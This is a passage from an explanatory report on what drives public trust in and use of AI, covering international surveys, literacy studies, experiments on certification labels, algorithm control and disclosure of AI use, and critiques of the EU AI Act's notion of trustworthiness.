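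**Age** does not explain the differences between countries any better. Excitement about AI is high in many countries with young populations, such as Indonesia (80 per cent) and India (67 per cent). But Nation Thailand's *UAE tops world for generative AI use as Singapore follows close behind* notes that it is also high in countries with older populations, such as Thailand (79 per cent) and South Korea (69 per cent). After controlling for age and education, Gillespie and colleagues still found higher trust in emerging economies. Young people are not uniformly optimistic, either. The News International's *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (2026) reports from Pew's newer survey that adults under 35 fear job losses more than older people do in countries as different as Canada, Sweden, India and Malaysia.

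Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI*, suggest that people in emerging economies trust and use AI more because they have more to gain from it. A chatbot that answers medical questions is more useful to someone who lives a day's travel from a doctor than to someone who lives near one. Half of the people in emerging economies thought the benefits of AI outweighed the risks, compared with 38 per cent in advanced ones. Expected gains can also change quickly, as attitudes did in Brazil. Between 2022 and 2024, the share of people there who thought the benefits outweighed the risks fell from 71 to 44 per cent and the share who were worried rose from half to three-quarters, while the country's culture, average age and income changed far less.

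**Confidence in government** to regulate AI varies widely between countries. In Pew's 2025 survey, 89 per cent of Indians trusted their country to regulate AI effectively, compared with 44 per cent of Americans and 22 per cent of Greeks. People who were enthusiastic about AI tended to be more confident. Stanford HAI reports that Southeast Asian countries are the most optimistic about AI and the most trusting of their governments to regulate it. These findings agree with the large institutional coefficient in Gillespie and colleagues' model.

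But much of this confidence may have little to do with AI. In Pew's 2025 survey, 54 per cent of Republicans but only 36 per cent of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI, a few months after a Republican became president. In 2026, according to The News International, people in Bangladesh, Malaysia, Pakistan and Sri Lanka trusted China to regulate AI more than they trusted the United States or the EU. Pew's Moira Fagan suggests that a better general opinion of China explains this. Few Sri Lankans are likely to have compared Chinese and European AI law. If people trust AI because they like those in charge of it, making a program fairer or safer may not gain its developer much trust.

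National culture probably explains less of people's attitudes to AI than the label "Worried West" implies. Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro (2026), in *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence*, analysed a 2024 survey of 29 countries about AI replacing workers, driving cars and performing surgery. Differences between countries accounted for only 5 to 7 per cent of the variation in attitudes. That figure includes the effects of income, law and other national differences, so culture's share is likely to be smaller.

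Generalisations about cultures also depend on the question asked. Few Japanese respondents in Gillespie and colleagues' survey were willing to trust AI, but Bautista and colleagues found that people in Japan and South Korea were consistently more comfortable than others with driverless cars and robotic surgery. People in the Philippines were the most concerned on all three questions, although Stanford HAI calls their region the most optimistic.

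Expected gains and confidence in institutions fit the evidence best, and both also predict individuals' attitudes in Gillespie and colleagues' model. But researchers have only a few dozen countries to compare, and the possible causes often occur together. Many poorer countries have younger populations, more to gain and different news about AI, so researchers cannot tell from national averages how much each contributes. Sometimes the cause may have nothing to do with AI. Diego-Rosell suggests that people who already live with stress and worry, as many do in Palestine, may carry those feelings over to AI.

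### Whether people who know more trust AI more

Fagan links the fear of job losses in rich countries to greater awareness of AI, since people who have heard more about AI are more likely to expect it to eliminate jobs. This seems to conflict with Gillespie and colleagues' model, in which people with more AI literacy trust AI slightly more.

In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (2025), Stephanie Tully, Chiara Longoni and Gil Appel combined data from several countries with six further studies. They concluded that people who know less about AI are typically more open to using it. Most of the people they asked to predict the result expected the opposite.

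Their explanation is that AI seems magical to people who do not know how it works. Someone who knows that a chatbot predicts words from patterns in its training data may be impressed when it writes a poem, but someone who does not know this is more likely to feel awe, which makes people want to use AI. The effect is strong for tasks that seem to need human qualities, such as humour or empathy, and weakens or reverses for other tasks, such as analysing data. Differences in how capable, ethical or dangerous people considered AI did not explain the result. This counts against the claim that trustworthiness brings adoption, because it suggests that people can be eager to use AI without thinking that it is especially trustworthy.

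The two teams measured knowledge differently, which may explain much of the conflict. Tully and colleagues tested what people knew, while Gillespie and colleagues mostly asked people to rate their own knowledge and ability. People can overrate themselves. Three in five respondents said they could use AI effectively, although about the same share had no training in it and half said they knew little about it. People who overrate both AI and their own understanding of it would raise the correlation between self-rated literacy and trust, but would do badly on a test.

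They also measured different outcomes. Gillespie and colleagues measured trust, and their coefficient controls for people's confidence in institutions and the benefits they expect. Tully and colleagues measured willingness to use AI. These can differ. A software engineer who knows when a chatbot is reliable may trust it and use it only in those cases, while her neighbour asks it about everything.

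Awareness of AI, as distinct from knowledge of it, is associated with more excitement within countries but more concern when countries are compared. In Pew's 2025 survey, people who were online almost constantly had heard more about AI and were more likely to be mainly excited about it. But people in richer countries, who have generally heard more about AI, are now more concerned about it. Some people who read a lot about AI may be learning how to use it, while others may be reading about layoffs.

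If Tully and colleagues are right, courses that explain how AI works could make some people less keen to use it. Companies that want more customers might be disappointed, but O'Neill would not count this as a failure if those people had trusted AI with tasks it does badly.

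## Whether making a system more trustworthy raises its use

Experiments, unlike surveys, can test whether developers gain users by making a system fairer, safer or more open. The most convincing experiments record what people do when a bad choice costs them money, but many others record only what people say they would do.

### Whether fairness attracts users

Carroll and colleagues cite three studies to support the idea that ethical design has practical benefits. Shin (2020) found that people who considered a personalised AI system fair, accountable and transparent trusted it more and found it more useful and convenient. Aysolmaz and colleagues (2023) linked perceived fairness, accountability and privacy to trust in automated decisions, and linked that trust to the intention to adopt them. Shao and colleagues (2024) found that people who thought a system was ethically designed considered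 it more useful and easier to use, and were more inclined to use it.

These results link people's opinions of a system to their other opinions and stated intentions, and someone who likes a product may rate it highly on everything, including fairness. None of the results comes from making a system fairer and observing what users did.

Tim Draws and colleagues (2021) ran an experiment that varied whether an app for financial decisions treated men and women unequally. When it did, people trusted the app less and were less likely to say they would use it. People who benefited from the bias lost as much trust as those it harmed.

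Unfairness can therefore deter people from using a system, but only if they know about it. A loan applicant sees only her own score, so someone usually has to tell her whether the program is fair.

### Certification labels

An auditor could use a label, like the ones on organic food, to tell people that an AI system is trustworthy. Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023) tested this idea in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* by surveying 302 people in Switzerland, a sample that matched the census on age and sex. Each person picked one high-stakes use of AI (diagnosis, hiring or loans) and one low-stakes use (music, route planning or price comparison). For each use, they rated from 0 to 100 how much they would trust the AI and how willing they would be to use it. They then learned about an existing Swiss label, for which auditors check 35 criteria on security, data protection, reliability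 and fair treatment of users, and rated the same AI again as if it had the label.

| Average rating | Without label | With label |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, high stakes | 49.4 | 58.5 |
| Willingness to use, high stakes | 52.9 | 61.3 |
| Trust, low stakes | 66.7 | 73.3 |
| Willingness to use, low stakes | 71.5 | 76.1 |

The label made more difference for high-stakes decisions, but people were still less willing to use labelled AI for these than unlabelled AI for low-stakes ones. Since the same people gave both sets of ratings, some may have guessed that the researchers expected the label to raise the ratings.

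Comparing separate groups avoids that problem. *Beyond Black Boxes* (de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments. In the first, 128 people, about two-thirds of them living in Germany, considered AI either with or without a label. The label raised trust and the intention to use the AI. In the later experiments, a label listing the principles of trustworthy AI worked better than a plain one, and people who had seen a labelled system trusted unlabelled systems less. Labels may therefore move customers from one company to another without raising the total use of AI. A small firm that builds a fair program but can't afford an audit could lose customers.

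*In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024), a preregistered online study, found that seals generally had no effect on trust in AI systems, except among people who trusted the institution that issued the seal. If that holds elsewhere, a government seal might raise trust in Singapore, where most people trust the state to regulate AI, but have little effect in the United States, where most do not.

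People may also misunderstand what a label certifies. Scharowski and colleagues interviewed 12 people about the Swiss label. Eleven said the security criteria covered what they had expected, but only two said this of "fair user interaction", which includes equal treatment and a ban on price discrimination based on users' data. Some feared that a label without figures on accuracy could lead to "blind trust".

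### Control over an algorithm

Human oversight is one of the European expert group's seven requirements, and giving people some control changes their behaviour. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) asked people to estimate how 20 American high-school students had ranked in a maths test. Participants could use their own estimates or those of a statistical model, which they knew was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. More accurate estimates earned them more money. The researchers ran the experiment with 288 people in a US university laboratory and repeated it with 816 people online.

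| What participants could do to the model's estimates | Chose the model, laboratory | Chose the model, online |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32% | 47% |
| Overrule 10 of the 20 | 73% | not tested |
| Adjust each by up to 10 percentiles | 76% | 71% |
| Adjust each by up to 5 percentiles | not tested | 71% |
| Adjust each by up to 2 percentiles | not tested | 68% |

People with some control over the model used it more and earned more as a result. In a third experiment, people who could adjust the model were more satisfied with the process and more likely to choose an algorithm for the next round of estimates.

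The amount of control people had hardly affected whether they used the model. Letting them adjust its estimates by 2 percentiles attracted almost as many users as letting them adjust by 10, even though 2 percentiles can do little to correct an estimate that is off by 17.5. Offering such token control helps a company win users for a good model, but it would probably also work for a bad one.

People also respond to the mere assurance that a human is involved. *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act* (Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2023) reviews research on AI in public services. In a Japanese experiment by Naomi Aoki, telling people that a human still took part in the decision increased the share who preferred a nursing care plan made with AI to one made without it. Gizem Yalcin and colleagues found in another experiment that US residents were less willing to bring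 a case before an algorithmic judge than a human one, although they expected the algorithm to be quicker and cheaper. Because the experiments concerned different services, they cannot show whether Japanese people and Americans value human involvement equally. Laux and colleagues warn that the assurance may raise trust even if the human has little or no influence on the result.

### When openness lowers trust

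Following a principle can also reduce trust. Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *The transparency dilemma*, found that people who disclosed that they had used AI were trusted less than people who did not. Eller College of Management's *Eller Research Shows Disclosing AI Use Can Backfire* reports 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants. The experiments covered tasks including writing, data analysis and art, and people including supervisors, subordinates and professors. Schilke and Reimann measured trust in the person who used AI, not trust in the AI or willingness to use it.

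They attribute the loss of trust to legitimacy, meaning whether people consider the conduct proper. A student who learns that her professor used AI to comment on her essay may feel that he skipped part of his job. Trust fell whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory, and rewording the disclosure did not prevent the loss. The loss was smaller, but still present, among people who liked technology and thought AI accurate.

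Openness lowers trust when the truth is worse than people had assumed. The student who is told nothing probably assumes that her professor wrote the comments, so her greater trust is based on a mistake. Seeing an algorithm's errors can also lower trust. In earlier work by Dietvorst and colleagues, most participants who knew nothing of a model's record chose its forecasts. Those who had seen it make mistakes were much more likely to avoid it, even if they had also seen it do better than a human. If a developer honestly reports a good program's failures, users may therefore turn to a person who makes more mistakes.

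One reply is that hiding the use of AI is also risky. According to the University of Arizona, where Schilke and Reimann work, people are trusted even less if someone else exposes their use of AI than if they disclose it themselves. Suppose that disclosure lowers trust in a professor by 10 points and exposure lowers it by 25. If the chance of exposure is *p*, silence lowers trust by 25 × *p* points on average, which is less than 10 whenever *p* is below 0.4. The figures are invented, but they show that honesty preserves more trust only if exposure is likely enough. Inspections and labelling laws make exposure more likely.

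The penalty may also fade as AI becomes a normal part of work, but nobody knows yet. A fuller explanation may help in some settings. Le, Khan, Li and Kunz, who studied advertising, write in a summary for SERVSIG, a network of service researchers, that companies can gain trust and clicks by clearly explaining how they used AI. This doesn't necessarily contradict Schilke and Reimann, since few people expect an advertisement to be someone's personal work.

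Culture may affect the size of the penalty. Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen and colleagues (2013) ran similar experiments on government openness, without AI, in the Netherlands and South Korea. Openness had little effect on trust in government in either country and sometimes lowered it, but the negative effect was much stronger in South Korea. The researchers attribute the difference to national values, but two countries are too few to rule out other causes, such as what citizens already thought of their governments.

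### Using good systems and avoiding poor ones

Total use is a bad measure of success if a misleading label can raise the use of a poor system and an honest warning can lower the use of a good one. Which systems people use is more informative. *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) examined this in a simulated market. Over ten rounds, participants worked on three kinds of task, such as spotting fake hotel reviews. Each time, they could decide for themselves or hand the decision to one of ten AI systems, some of them poor. Some participants knew nothing about the individual systems, others saw how accurate each one was, and one group also saw a score for the quality of each system's data.

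Participants who saw the accuracy scores did not hand over more decisions to AI, but they picked better systems when they handed one over. The improvement was large enough to offset a doubling in the number of poor systems. Without any information, people used AI too little when poor systems were rare and too much when poor systems were common.

Even the participants who saw both scores used AI less than they should have. They avoided the poor systems, but handed over only about 58 per cent of their decisions, although the good systems were right 90 per cent of the time. They ended up about 20 per cent worse off than if they had handed over everything. Erlei and colleagues suggest that risk aversion may be part of the reason. The experiment measured real choices, but the systems differed only in how accurate their predictions were, and people might respond differently to scores for fairness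 or privacy.

Erlei and colleagues cite field studies of other markets which suggest that published scores can change what businesses do as well as what customers choose. When restaurants had to display their hygiene grades prominently, customers moved towards the cleaner ones and hygiene improved. Public report cards on health care also influenced patients, but some providers responded by avoiding patients who were likely to do badly. An AI developer could similarly improve a published score by testing its program on easy cases.

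Explanations do not always help people tell good systems from poor ones. Erlei and colleagues cite experiments by Biermann and colleagues in which people struggled to judge the quality of an algorithm's predictions both before and after using it, and explanations could make judging harder. A chatbot that fluently explains why a mole is harmless may reassure a patient whether or not the explanation is right.

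Users may eventually stop using a system that falls short of its label. According to OwnYourAI, an AI vendor that summarises research on certification, people lose trust more sharply in an unreliable system if it is certified, because they expected more of it. But they have to notice the failure first, and they need another system to switch to.

People who depend on a public service often have no alternative. Laux and colleagues mention a Dutch program that predicted welfare fraud in poor neighbourhoods and a Danish one that profiled families to find vulnerable children. Both stopped operating because of widespread criticism rather than a loss of customers. Such criticism may be weaker when an algorithm is at fault, since Yochanan Bigman and colleagues found in 2022 that discrimination by an algorithm causes less outrage than discrimination by a person.

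### Acceptable risk in the EU's AI Act

The European Commission based its AI policy on the expectation that people would trust trustworthy systems and therefore use them more. Its 2020 policy paper called trustworthiness a "prerequisite" for the uptake of AI. *Beyond Trustworthy AI* points out that Article 1 of the final AI Act still includes the aim to "promote the uptake of human-centric and trustworthy artificial intelligence".

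Laux and colleagues argue that the European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act conflates trustworthiness with acceptable risk. Under the draft, a high-risk system had to pass an assessment before going on sale, and its remaining risks had to be acceptable. Developers could often carry out the assessment themselves.

Laux and colleagues see trustworthiness as something that developers and institutions have to keep earning through checks, communication and accountability. To see why, suppose a developer's experts decide that it is acceptable for a program for detecting welfare fraud to wrongly accuse one claimant in 200. The claimants bear the risk but had no part in that decision, and they may reject it. The program may also become less accurate after its release, as people's jobs and families change. Laux and colleagues add that calling a system trustworthy by law confuses the trust people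 have with the trust they ought to have.

Outside assessors would not necessarily solve the problem. Under the draft, developers could choose their assessor and would pay its fee, which gives the assessor a reason to be lenient. Suppose that 80 of 100 programs are good and 20 are poor, and that every assessor passes 76 of the good ones. If a strict assessor passes two of the poor ones, the share of poor programs among those with a label is

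2 / (76 + 2) ≈ 0.03, or 3 per cent.

If a lenient assessor passes 18 of them, the share is

18 / (76 + 18) ≈ 0.19, or 19 per cent,

which is almost the same as the 20 per cent among all programs. The lenient assessor's label is nearly worthless, but it could attract just as many users, because most people cannot tell how strict the assessor was.

*How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment* offers a more favourable reading. High-risk systems have to carry the CE mark, which people in Europe know from toys and kettles, and regulators oversee the process behind it. Few parents test a toy for lead, and relying on the mark instead is sensible as long as regulators catch manufacturers who misuse it. A law on AI also has to set some threshold, or nobody would know which systems they may sell. The criticism by Laux and colleagues is therefore a stronger objection to calling every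 system above the threshold "trustworthy" than to having a threshold.

They also doubt that the law would affect trust as the Commission wanted. If people accept a technology's risks because they trust the regulators, the Act will mainly reassure those who already trust the regulators. None of the empirical studies in their review had participants from the EU. The largely German sample in de Almeida and colleagues' first experiment partly fills that gap, but the experiment tested a label rather than the law.

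### Moral and commercial reasons

The moral case for the principles does not depend on these results. A bank that refuses a woman a loan because of her ethnicity wrongs her even if its profits rise. The people AI harms are often not its customers. For example, when an employer buys a hiring program, the applicants whom the program unfairly rejects have no say in the purchase.

Carroll and colleagues reply that moral reasons alone have achieved little. Organisations have published hundreds of ethical frameworks, yet developers still report pressure to put performance and innovation first. The researchers argue that companies will take ethics seriously if it serves their business, and that designers should therefore start from what users want. Niniane Paeffgen, the director of the foundation that launched the Swiss label, expressed a similar hope when she told Swissinfo that responsible behaviour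 should become "a competitive advantage for businesses".

But a company that followed only its customers' wishes would neglect principles such as sustainability and solidarity, which counted least in Carroll and colleagues' experiment. Customers also reward the features they can see, and if letting people adjust an estimate by 2 percentiles attracts as many users as giving them real control, a company has little commercial reason to offer more.

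Carroll and colleagues' argument concerns situations without binding rules. Where companies face legal fines for discrimination and inspectors look for it, a bank has a commercial reason to make its loan program fair even if no customer would notice the bias.
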